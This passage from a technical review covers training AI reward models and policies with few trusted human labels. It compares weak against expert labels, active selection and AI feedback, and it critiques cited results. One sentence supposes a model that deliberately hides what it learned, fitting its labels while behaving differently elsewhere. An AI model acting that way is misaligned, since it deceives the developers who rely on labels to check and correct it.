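The main limitation for a developer with few labels is that the method starts with supervised training on 43,500 traces, all with correct final answers. Learning from eight problems is much less impressive after that much training. The method saves trusted labels only if the traces are already available or a stronger model can write them.

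### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

A policy can also improve from responses no better than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had two small models answer the same 271,000 prompts and always treated the larger model's response as better. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

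| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Score of the 8B model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various models, many much larger | 63.0 |

The best pairs matched the original data, which had cost about $10,000 to grade with GPT-4o. But the Qwen 3B model was no weaker than the 8B model on average, and it scored twice as high on a set of mathematics problems (63.1 against 31.2), so not all of this gain took the 8B model beyond its teacher. The other two rows are better evidence that a policy can learn from weaker models. With the Llama pairs, for example, the 8B model's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 76.0% to 81.5%, although the better Llama model scored only 75.7%.

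A model can learn more from a preference pair than from either response alone because DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Faults that both responses share largely cancel, so the model learns mainly from their differences. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy the preferred response, including all its faults.

Geng and colleagues isolated this effect by counting bold headings. A Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Training on the reversed pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it.

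The 81 headings also show the danger of this method, which is that a preference pair indicates the direction in which the policy should change but not how far. If the larger model's responses are also consistently longer, DPO may exaggerate length just as much, so developers should check such pairs for style differences before using them.

Geng and colleagues also proved that the method can work in a simple case, logistic regression. They describe each model by a direction and measure its quality by the cosine of the angle between this direction and the ideal one. Let s be the student's cosine, b the better teacher's and w the worse teacher's. A suitable amount of training improves the student if

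(b − w)(1 − s²) > s × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error. For a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.072, so training helps if the overlap is below 0.09. Unrelated errors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is near zero. But language models learn from similar text, so their errors may be related. Training for too long can make the student fit the teachers' errors.

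The quality of the pairs still matters. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The benefit generally grew with the difference in quality up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the policy to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. Both responses were probably much better than the policy's own, and DPO made both less likely.

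These experiments use DPO, and a similar method in one check, but no reinforcement learning. They show that unlabelled pairs can produce a better starting policy, but they do not show that this policy would learn more from a reward model.

### Scoring against noisy data instead of copying it

Noisy text can also do less harm as a source of rewards than as text to imitate. In *RECIPE*, Seminara, Furnari and Torresani (2026) trained models to write the remaining steps of a task, such as preparing a salad, from a video of the first few. Clean annotations for such videos are scarce, but 1.2 million instructional videos have automatic speech transcripts.

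Their reward measures how closely a plan matches these transcripts. To keep the policy from earning rewards by repeating the steps already done, Seminara and colleagues first score those steps alone, then calculate how much of the remaining distance to a perfect match the new steps cover:

progress = (score with new steps − score without them) / (1 − score without them)

If the earlier steps score 0.60 and the full plan scores 0.70, the new steps cover 25% of the distance from 0.60 to 1, and the reward is 0.70. If the full plan scores only 0.62, they cover 5%, which is below the required 10%, so the policy gets a small penalty instead. Without the comparison with the earlier steps, accuracy fell by 6 points on familiar datasets and 9 on unfamiliar ones.

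Seminara and colleagues then gradually replaced the human annotations of the training videos with descriptions a model extracted. An AI judge compared each policy's plans with human-written ones. Each table cell gives the percentage score on familiar datasets, then on unfamiliar ones.

| Policy size | Before training | Reinforcement learning, all human annotation | Reinforcement learning, all extracted |
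|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5 / 0.7 | 9.1 / 7.3 | 11.9 / 9.1 |
| 3B | 31.4 / 23.1 | 39.2 / 39.4 | 38.6 / 36.0 |
| 7B | 39.2 / 32.5 | 46.6 / 46.1 | 46.3 / 46.3 |

Reinforcement learning worked about as well without human annotation, except that the 3-billion-parameter policy lost 3.4 points on unfamiliar datasets. Supervised fine-tuning was much more sensitive to the source of annotation and did best with a mixture of human and extracted annotation. On unfamiliar datasets, the same policy scored 23.1% before training, but only 12.8% after fine-tuning with three quarters of the annotation extracted and 13.7% with all of it extracted. In supervised training, the policy copies text that contains the extraction errors, whereas in reinforcement learning the errors affect only the description of the earlier steps and the policy still writes its own continuation.

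Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did not help here, unlike the reasoning traces in Rahman and colleagues' study. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter policies could already write passable plans, and the reward gave partial credit, so there was less need to raise the initial success rate. The human annotations also showed only one order of steps for each task, although several were often possible. The fine-tuned policy scored 0.165 on a measure of how much ten plans for the same task differed, compared with 0.348 before training and 0.373 after reinforcement learning alone. Preparation therefore helps when it adds an ability the policy lacks, but can do harm if it mainly makes the policy's output less varied.

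### Preferences during pretraining

An older idea is to use the weak signal during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence of the training text with an automatic reward function, such as a classifier for offensive language. They put a "good" tag before sentences that scored above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. The model learned from all the text, and they prompted it with the "good" tag to generate responses. Askell and colleagues had used similar labels for reward models, but here the tags controlled what the policy wrote.

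For models with 124 million parameters, tagging the text throughout training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also worked better than starting later, with a score of 0.0013 for leaks of personal information, compared with 0.0018 when tagging began halfway through training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The same programs tagged the training text and produced these scores, so they may have missed some toxic text or personal information and made the improvement look larger than it was. Korbak and colleagues left out their reinforcement learning runs because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning, so the study contains no comparison with well-tuned RLHF.

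The method is unlikely to be as sample-efficient as RLHF for producing an assistant, but it might mean less RLHF is needed afterwards. If the scores come from a trained reward model, that model needs as many human labels as it would for RLHF. It also has to score the entire pretraining text, but developers can reuse the scores in later training runs.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with harmfulness tags, rewritten web pages and examples of refusals. Before any fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 44% after ordinary pretraining, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tags. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that introducing such measures after 20 to 60% of pretraining often gave the most robust models with ordinary decoding. Starting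 at the beginning worked better when the decoding method also steered the model towards safe text.

### Signs that a policy is not ready

The easiest check is to sample 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and count the prompts with no successes. One such prompt is weak evidence, since a policy with a 5% success rate fails all 16 times in 44% of cases, but a large share of them is a warning. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between this share and performance across training checkpoints. Some correlation is expected, because a model that solves fewer problems will usually score lower on other problems too.

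If only experts can judge success, checking every response would use up the label budget. A developer can instead have the reward model pick the best of the 16 responses to each of 50 prompts and ask an expert to judge only those picks. If the expert rejects most of them, the developer should have the expert judge some of the other responses, to find out whether the reward model ranked better responses too low or the policy produced none.

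A reward that stays flat near its minimum during training suggests that most groups contain no success. Easier prompts or more supervised preparation are likely to help more than additional training steps. A reward that quickly levels off near its maximum while results on held-out prompts stay flat suggests memorisation. In that case, Rahman and colleagues advise using compute for better preparation instead of longer reinforcement learning.

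Nearly identical samples are another bad sign, because they leave GRPO with little to compare. When a reward model supplies the scores, developers should check how widely they vary within each group before GRPO rescales them. If two responses that an expert considers equally good often differ in score by as much as the whole group does, the advantages are mostly noise. Even varied samples don't prove that a policy is ready, as Llama's results in mathematics show.

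Someone should also read a sample of the correct answers and check whether the reasoning supports them. An unsupported answer may be a guess or a memorised result, and rewarding it strengthens the faulty reasoning along with the answer. An AI judge can check many more responses than a person can, but its verdicts need checking too. Rahman and colleagues had people check their AI judge's verdicts only on a small scale.

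## Spending a small budget of human labels

A developer with a pretrained reward model and a policy that sometimes writes good answers still has to buy trusted labels. The same money can pay for a few careful judgements or many quick ones. The developer also has to choose which responses people will judge, because most will never get a human label.

### A few good labels or many cheap ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared the two options on yes-or-no questions with known answers, using many of the same tasks as Burns and colleagues. Good labels were the correct answers, at an assumed price of $1 each, and weak labels were answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 10 cents each. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on weak labels first and then on good ones, and tried many ways of dividing each budget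 between the two. The table gives the best division at each budget, averaged over three tasks.

| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget regimes. In the *quantity-dominant* regime, up to about $64, the developer can afford hardly any good labels, so all the money should go on weak ones. In the *quality-dominant* regime, from about $1,000, good labels alone can almost fully train the model, and weak ones add little. In the *mixed* regime between them, the model first learns most of what it can from weak labels, and after that a dollar spent on good labels helps more. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were weak, and these accounted for roughly half the spending.

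The accounting favours the weak labels because the budgets exclude the 8,000 correct answers on which the small Qwen model was first trained, which would have cost $8,000 at the assumed price. Mallen and Belrose also picked the best division of the budget after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose one in advance. The general pattern changed little when they varied the price of a weak label from 1 cent to 50 cents. Putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt during training raised accuracy by 5 points at $65 and by 0 to 3 points at the other budgets.

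These experiments differ from training a reward model. The strong model had probably learned many of the answers already, so the labels mainly had to elicit them. Judging hours of work by a coding agent would be a more relevant test, and good labels cost the most there. A hurried person may also make different mistakes from a small language model. The experiments don't examine a model that deliberately hides what it has learned, which could fit the labels and still behave differently elsewhere.

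Larger models seem to need fewer good labels. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 good labels brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge but didn't reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels helped it. But GPT-4o-mini had already been through post-training and kept its original output layer, while the Llama models started with a new one. Comparing several sizes from a single family would test the effect of model size more cleanly.

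The closest evidence on preference data comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who found that performance plateaued with cheap synthetic pairs and that two of their three models passed that plateau with human pairs. This looks like the start of a mixed regime, although they didn't train on the synthetic pairs first and the human pairs afterwards.

Later research has not removed the need for good labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained on weak labels still fall short of models trained on correct ones. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods that use either no labels or labels only on easy examples. They built datasets around three problems that these methods would face in practice, and no method did reliably well on all three.

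Annotators' instructions also affect label quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unmonitored annotators will save effort by answering at random. Monitoring is difficult because two honest people can prefer different responses. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. This takes longer than reading two answers and picking one, but it catches errors a quick reader would miss.

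*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends putting more effort into each comparison when human labels are the bottleneck, by having the annotator pick the best of N responses instead of the better of two. When an AI judge supplies the labels, the paper recommends a smaller N and more prompts. It says finding the best response takes log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Eight responses take three rounds and seven comparisons. If an expert makes all seven, the developer should keep them all as labels.

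### Dividing $10,000

Suppose an expert label costs $20 and a weak label costs 10 cents. A budget of $10,000 then buys 500 expert labels or 100,000 weak ones.

If weak labels contain only random errors, they win easily. As shown earlier, a label with error rate e carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a clean one when the two responses are evenly matched. At an error rate of 35%, the 100,000 weak labels are worth 9,000 clean ones, 18 times as many as the experts could provide. The two purchases are equal only when

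(1 − 2e)² × 100,000 = 500

which gives e = 46.5%. The weak labels could be barely better than coin flips and still be the better purchase. Even for pairs where careful judges would agree nine times out of ten, the break-even error rate is about 44%. Experts make random errors too, which makes the comparison worse for them.

The case for experts therefore depends on systematic error. Take the earlier example, in which a short answer is better than a long one by half a point but weak labels favour length by a full point. With n labels on pairs like this, the estimated difference in scores has a standard error of

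1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

where p is the share of labels that favour the short answer. Experts choose it 62% of the time, so 500 of their labels give an estimate of 0.50 ± 0.09. The 100,000 weak labels give −0.50 ± 0.007, a very precise estimate of the wrong number. The expert labels are more accurate here unless the bias is smaller than about 0.09 points, which is enough to change roughly two choices in a hundred.

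*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly finds, in a more general setting, that training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer, however many labels there are.

But 500 expert labels can't replace the weak ones either, because they are enough to correct only a few consistent habits. If the only problem is length, for example, the corrected score is

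weak score + c × length

and the experts have to supply only one number, c. Fine-tuning adjusts many more numbers than this, so it uses the labels less efficiently, and the proof by Driss and colleagues shows that it may leave part of the bias in place.

One way to divide the money is as follows:

| Purchase | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pairs for the first stage | 20,000 | $2,000 |
| Expert pairs for fine-tuning | 300 | $6,000 |
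| Expert pairs for testing | 100 | $2,000 |

Buying 20,000 weak labels instead of 100,000 raises the standard error in the length example from 0.007 to 0.015, which hardly matters next to a bias of a full point. The 300 expert labels could estimate the correction to within about 0.12. Even if the weak errors were purely random, the combination would be better than the expert labels alone. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, derive a bound for this case. Adding AI labels to clean ones divides the policy's distance from the best possible policy by at least

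√(1 + (number of AI labels × (1 − 2e)²) / number of clean labels)

For 20,000 weak labels with 35% random errors and 300 clean labels, this is 2.6. The bound doesn't cover systematic errors.

Testing takes a large share of a small budget. The pilot test described earlier, with 300 trusted pairs and second judgements on 100 of them, would cost $8,000 at this price. With only 100 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a 95% interval from about 61% to 79%. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure but not to choose between similar models. Dorner and Hardt prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to find the better of two classifiers is to buy one label for each of many examples rather than several for each of a few. Second judgements are therefore worth buying only to learn how often experts agree.

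These proportions are a starting point. The budget buys 500 good labels, which falls in the mixed regime for the 8-billion-parameter model in Mallen and Belrose's experiments. But a good label here costs 200 times as much as a weak one, compared with at most 100 times in their study, and their tasks were easier. If a developer's first-stage reward model already agrees with the experts as often as the experts agree with each other, the developer can stop buying training labels.

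### Using a reward model to find likely mistakes

Instead of labelling pairs at random, people can correct the labels that a model probably got wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them:

1. GPT-4o chooses the better response in every pair, following a description of the task and a list of criteria.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. The developer subtracts the score of the response GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose, and sorts the pairs by the result.
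4. At the very bottom of the list, the developer reverses GPT-4o's labels without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above these.
5. The next training set contains the human labels, each repeated four times, and the GPT-4o labels with which the reward model agrees most. It leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between.
6. A new reward model trains on this set, and the cycle returns to step 3.

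The method works because the reward model can't easily memorise every label, so it learns the patterns that most of them share. A pair whose label goes against these patterns gets a small or negative difference in scores. Two sharp bends in the curve of sorted differences mark where strong agreement ends and where doubtful labels begin. If strong agreement ends at a difference of +2, for example, the developer reverses the labels of pairs below −2.

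Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 161,000 comparisons of assistant responses, and TL;DR, a set of 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the cycle on a random quarter of each set, adding human labels for 4% of that quarter in each round. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the full set raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The final reward model then relabelled the full set for DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting 3-billion-parameter policies with the same policy before DPO.

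| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after the changes described below | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Even 6 to 7% amounts to about 9,700 labels for HH-RLHF and 6,500 for TL;DR, which would cost about $193,000 and $130,000 at $20 per label. The experiments don't show how well the method would work with 300 labels.

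The standard for "full human" performance is also unusual. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues considered many of the original human labels wrong, so they trained a reward model on them and reversed every label with which it disagreed. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the resulting labels as correct in all their experiments and used them whenever the method required a human label, so they collected no new human judgments. Reversing the labels improved the policies, as the last two rows show, but it also made the labels easier for another reward model to learn, because the first had already reversed those that didn't fit its patterns. RLTHF's lead over the full human labels probably comes from another round of fitting labels to a reward model's patterns.

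Random correction is a weak baseline. If GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of the pairs, having humans relabel a random 6% of them corrects only 1.5% of the labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues report that, with 6% human labels, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection did on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

The choice of pairs doesn't explain all of this gain. In another experiment, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without repeating human labels and removing doubtful pairs, accuracy reached only 75.8%, even though people still labelled the pairs the method picked. The random baseline isn't described as using either step. A fairer test would also repeat the human labels on randomly chosen pairs four times and remove the doubtful pairs.

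RLTHF is also poorly suited to finding systematic errors. If GPT-4o has a consistent bias toward long answers, the reward model learns the same bias. The mislabelled pairs then get large positive differences and go to the top of the list, where people rarely look. The method's check of the top region covers less than 0.1% of the data and would reveal only a major disagreement.

### Checking confident labels

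Xu, Parmar and colleagues designed *CoAct* to catch confident mistakes as well as doubtful labels. The policy writes several solutions to a problem. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response. When enough solutions agree, the method keeps most pairs without consulting a trusted labeller. When too few agree, it sends the pairs with the least agreement to the labeller.

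A policy can repeatedly give the same wrong answer, so the method also has the labeller check some high-agreement problems. It chooses those least similar, in the model's internal representation, to problems the labeller has already confirmed as correct. It then uses confirmed problems as examples for writing new ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of the two models in the study started at 23.5%. After four rounds, it reached 34.6% with randomly chosen pairs, 36.6% with the most uncertain pairs and 43.6% with *CoAct*. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of routing, because *CoAct* also trains on the pairs it labels itself and on the new problems. On harder competition mathematics, *CoAct* scored 8.5% after the first round, compared with 11.4% for random choice. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't apply directly to essays or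 advice.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* instead looks for errors by testing its reward model, which is trained on AI labels, on human-labelled pairs. For each pair the model gets wrong, the developers find up to eight similar unlabelled pairs, which language models then label using human judgements as examples. They find four similar pairs if the reward model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.6, and only one at 0.9. Because the search starts where the reward model disagrees with people, it can find a bias that the model shares with the AI labels, provided the human-labelled pairs include cases where the bias leads to the wrong choice.

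### Asking about uncertain cases

A simpler rule is to ask people about the examples on which the model is least sure. Mallen and Belrose tried this after the weak-label stage, buying good labels for the questions where the model's probability was closest to 50%. With a budget of $257, accuracy was 79%, compared with 77% when the questions were chosen at random. At $1,025 and $4,097 there was no difference. Results varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so the gain at $257 may be due to chance.

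Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether active selection beats random selection in online DPO, where the current policy generates new responses and a judge labels pairs of them throughout training. They used policies of up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges, including models from the GPT-5 family. Active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The extra computing would be worthwhile if it saved expert labels at $20 each, but it didn't save any.

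The one exception was on harmlessness, where randomly chosen pairs sometimes made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model collapse, with average losses of about 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks. With active selection, its scores hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the other models.

The selection rule may partly explain the null result. Oh and colleagues first chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, but then chose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, where the policy already had a clear preference. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs with a small difference and reports better results than selection by margin. However, it selected from existing preference datasets, so it reduced the training data, not the number of labels people had to provide. Ye and Benton also found no benefit from selecting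 which samples should receive written feedback.

Choosing queries by model uncertainty can work less well with real annotators. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models for simulated control tasks. When a program supplied the labels, active queries matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks. When crowdworkers supplied them, no active method beat the same method with randomly chosen queries. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers held several conflicting preferences. Extra labels can help a model learn a pattern it hasn't yet learned, but they can't resolve disagreement between people.

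A reasonable plan for the 300 expert training labels in the example budget is to label 200 random pairs, then look for patterns in the reward model's errors before buying the rest. A length bias as strong as the one in the pilot example would be easy to see with 200 pairs. The other 100 labels can then go to pairs where the shorter response seems better. Two purchases are probably enough, since Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues gained up to 4.2 points from labelling in rounds but saw no clear benefit from smaller rounds. The 100 test pairs should stay random, because accuracy on deliberately difficult pairs doesn't show how the reward model will do on ordinary ones.

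## Adding AI feedback to a few human labels

Three hundred expert labels cover a tiny fraction of the responses a policy generates during training. A language model can label many more, either by following written instructions or by learning from the experts' labels first.

### How a model produces a preference label

The developer gives the model an instruction or principle (for example, to choose the less harmful response), the user's prompt and two responses marked A and B. The text ends where the next token should be one of the two letters. The developer reads the probability of each letter and rescales:

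P(A preferred) = P("A") / [P("A") + P("B")]

If the letters have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, the result is 0.75. A reward model can use this number as its training target, much as *VPO* uses vote counts.

Asking in both orders, as GRAM does, reduces a labeller's bias towards the first or second response. Suppose the better response leads by d in log-odds, and the favoured position adds b. The better response then gets probabilities of

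sigmoid(d + b) and sigmoid(d − b)

With d = 0.5 and b = 1, these are 0.82 and 0.38, so asking only once can give the wrong label. Their average, 0.60, picks the right response and is close to the unbiased value of 0.62. With b = 3, the average is only 0.52, almost a tie. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities removes b exactly. Neither method removes a preference for long answers, because a response keeps its length when the order changes.

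### What Constitutional AI and RLAIF replaced

Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) used AI labels only for harmlessness. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticised its answers according to a written principle and revised them. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the revisions. Next, a model compared pairs of new responses, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 for each pair. When this model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% worked better.

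Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on these labels for harmlessness and on about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the policy less harmful than an assistant trained on human labels for both qualities. The method therefore replaced human labels only for harmlessness and still needed many for helpfulness.

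Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two sources of labels more directly in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained one reward model on people's choices between summaries and another on a large model's choices, then used each for reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the supervised starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. When raters compared the two policies with each other, they chose each equally often. The AI-labelled run still depended on people, because the starting model had learned from human-written summaries and the researchers used human preferences to check which labelling prompts worked best.

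Later work suggests that a labeller also benefits from examples of the standard it should apply. A very small model trained on human choices can do about as well as a much larger one that is only prompted.

### Training a small labeller on human choices

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, took 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and hid the human labels on half of them. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on the other half with DPO. To label each hidden pair, this model picked the response with the higher implied DPO score, β times the log-ratio. They then fine-tuned larger policies on the chosen responses and trained them with DPO on the new labels, without reinforcement learning.

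The small model's labels matched the human labels only 60.6% of the time. Yet a separate reward model gave a higher average score to a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on the small model's labels (4.84) than to one trained on the human labels for the same pairs (4.63). The differences were similar for policies of up to 13 billion parameters. When GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 100 prompts, the two sides won about equally often.

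The weak labels appear to have done about as well as the human ones, but not clearly better. In five more runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter experiment, with different splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference of 0.14 between the averages is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23.

Tao and Li also reduced the labelled share:

| Labelled share | Human labels for the small model | Policy score, weak labels | Policy score, human labels |
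|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50,000 | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| 1/4 | 25,000 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 1/8 | 12,500 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/16 | 6,250 | 4.31 | 4.37 |

The last column is odd because the policy in the bottom row scored lower than the one in the top row, despite having nearly twice as many human labels. Each policy in that column trained on the pairs outside the labelled share. Something other than the number of labels must affect these scores.

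Another experiment suggests that the test is not very sensitive to labels. Tao and Li trained a policy only on pairs where the weak label contradicted the human one, and it still scored 4.0, up from 2.2 before any fine-tuning. Much of that rise probably comes from learning to answer like an assistant, which the policy can do from almost any response in the dataset.

The weak labels are also less bad than they seem from the 60.6% figure. Most of the disagreements were over pairs of similar quality, and the separate reward model agreed with the small model in 44.3% of them.

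GPT-4, given only a prompt, was no better as a labeller than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the human choices. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels scored 4.52, and the one trained on the Llama model's labels scored 4.91. This gap is no larger than the spread between runs, so it doesn't establish a ranking, but it gives no sign that a larger labeller produces a better policy.

### Weighting labels by confidence

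Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, changed both the labeller and the use of its labels. Their small model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. On HH-RLHF, a 125-million-parameter version agreed with people on 63.8% of pairs, while their version of Tao and Li's labeller managed only 52.1%. They then multiply the DPO loss on each pair by

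weight = 2 × sigmoid(score of chosen response − score of rejected response) − 1

A score difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, a difference of 1 gives 0.46 and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. If the labeller's probabilities are accurate, the weight equals 1 − 2e, where e is the chance that the label is wrong, so a label with a 50% chance of being wrong has no influence.

Afzali and colleagues also used direct preference tuning, training policies with DPO and two of its variants. Averaged over three datasets and two policies, training on the weighted weak labels scored about three points higher than training on human labels for the same pairs. The score is the percentage of test prompts on which a reward model rates the trained policy's response higher than that of a supervised starting model.

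That measure has problems. A 13-billion-parameter policy trained on the labels with 52.1% agreement, barely better than chance, scored 56.7, while one trained on human labels scored 56.9. The starting models also differed, because each learned from the responses its own labeller had chosen. If the researchers compared each policy with its own starting model, poor labels would have made that model easier to beat. Comparing the policies directly avoids this problem. On all four datasets tested, the reward model scored the 7-billion-parameter policy trained on weighted labels above the one trained on human labels more than half the time.

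In the best-known result, a policy trained with 20% of the human labels scored 70.3, compared with 69.7 for DPO trained on all of them. Afzali and colleagues describe this 20% as 34,000 samples, but after they removed long texts the dataset had 70,781 training pairs, and 20% of that is about 14,000. The 0.6-point lead comes from a single run. Elsewhere, the paper reports higher scores on the same dataset, 71.9 and 72.7, for two policies trained on all the human labels.

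A comparison with DPO on only the labelled pairs is more useful to a developer who can't buy the remaining labels. Weak labelling did better than this baseline at every share of labelled data tested. Part of the gain may come from the extra responses, since the weakly labelled set is four times as large as the labelled one when 20% of the data is labelled.

With fewer human labels, the labeller itself gets worse. This table shows how often the 125-million-parameter model agreed with people.

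| Share used to train the labeller | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| 30% | 65.3% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| 50% | 65.3% | 67.1% | 62.2% |

Agreement stops improving at around 30 to 40%. At 10%, a labeller trained on one quality is clearly better than one trained on both, although the combined set has twice as many pairs. The two qualities sometimes conflict, because refusing a request can be harmless but unhelpful. A developer with few labels should probably train on one quality at a time.

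Agreement of 62% is better than it looks, because people's labels contain errors too. If two annotators agree on 63% of helpfulness comparisons, as in the figure from Banerjee and colleagues, and their errors are independent, each is right about 75% of the time. Even a perfect labeller would then match only 75% of the human labels. A labeller with error rate e agrees with a person of error rate h at a rate a, where

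2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2h)

For 61.9% agreement, this gives an accuracy of about 73%. By this estimate, a model trained on roughly 3,500 human labels is almost as accurate as one annotator, which would help explain why weak labels can match human ones. The estimate fails if the labeller and the annotators share a bias, because their shared errors then count as agreement.

The labeller also did poorly when Afzali and colleagues used it in an online version of DPO, where it labelled new responses that the policy wrote during training. On HH-RLHF, the policy scored 55.1 with weighted labels, compared with 85.3 with labels from a public reward model of the same size. On summaries it scored 46.2, so the reward model preferred the starting model more often than not. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the policy's new responses and the older pairs used to train the labeller.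 Reinforcement learning creates the same difference, so success with a fixed set of pairs is weak evidence that a labeller can serve as a reward model.

### Labelling single responses with a threshold

Specialised fields often have plenty of questions with one good answer each, but no second answer for comparison. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use such text together with a few labelled pairs. They score a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy, multiplied by a constant, and train as follows:

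1. Score the preferred and rejected responses in the labelled pairs.
2. Find the threshold δ that minimises ½ × (share of preferred responses below δ) + ½ × (share of rejected responses above δ).
3. Treat each unpaired response as a winner if it scores above δ and as a loser if it scores below. Its imaginary opponent scores exactly δ.
4. Train the policy on both kinds of data, then update the threshold as the scores change.

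Training starts with only the labelled pairs and gradually shifts to the unpaired text. In the smallest run on UltraFeedback, with 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses, the weight on the labelled loss can fall to about 3%. By then most of the training signal comes from the policy's own scores, so training can reinforce the policy's early mistakes.

The method assumes that good and bad responses have clearly different scores. Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate all the winners from all the losers with high probability if extreme scores are rare and the two averages are far enough apart. For 611 pairs, equal spreads σ and 95% certainty, their condition requires a gap of

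2σ × √(2 ln(2 × 611 / 0.05)) ≈ 9σ

Real scores overlap far more than this. If winners' and losers' scores are normally distributed and the winner outscores the loser in 70% of pairs, the two means are only about 0.74σ apart, and even the best threshold misclassifies 36% of responses. The method can still help at that error rate, but the proof no longer applies.

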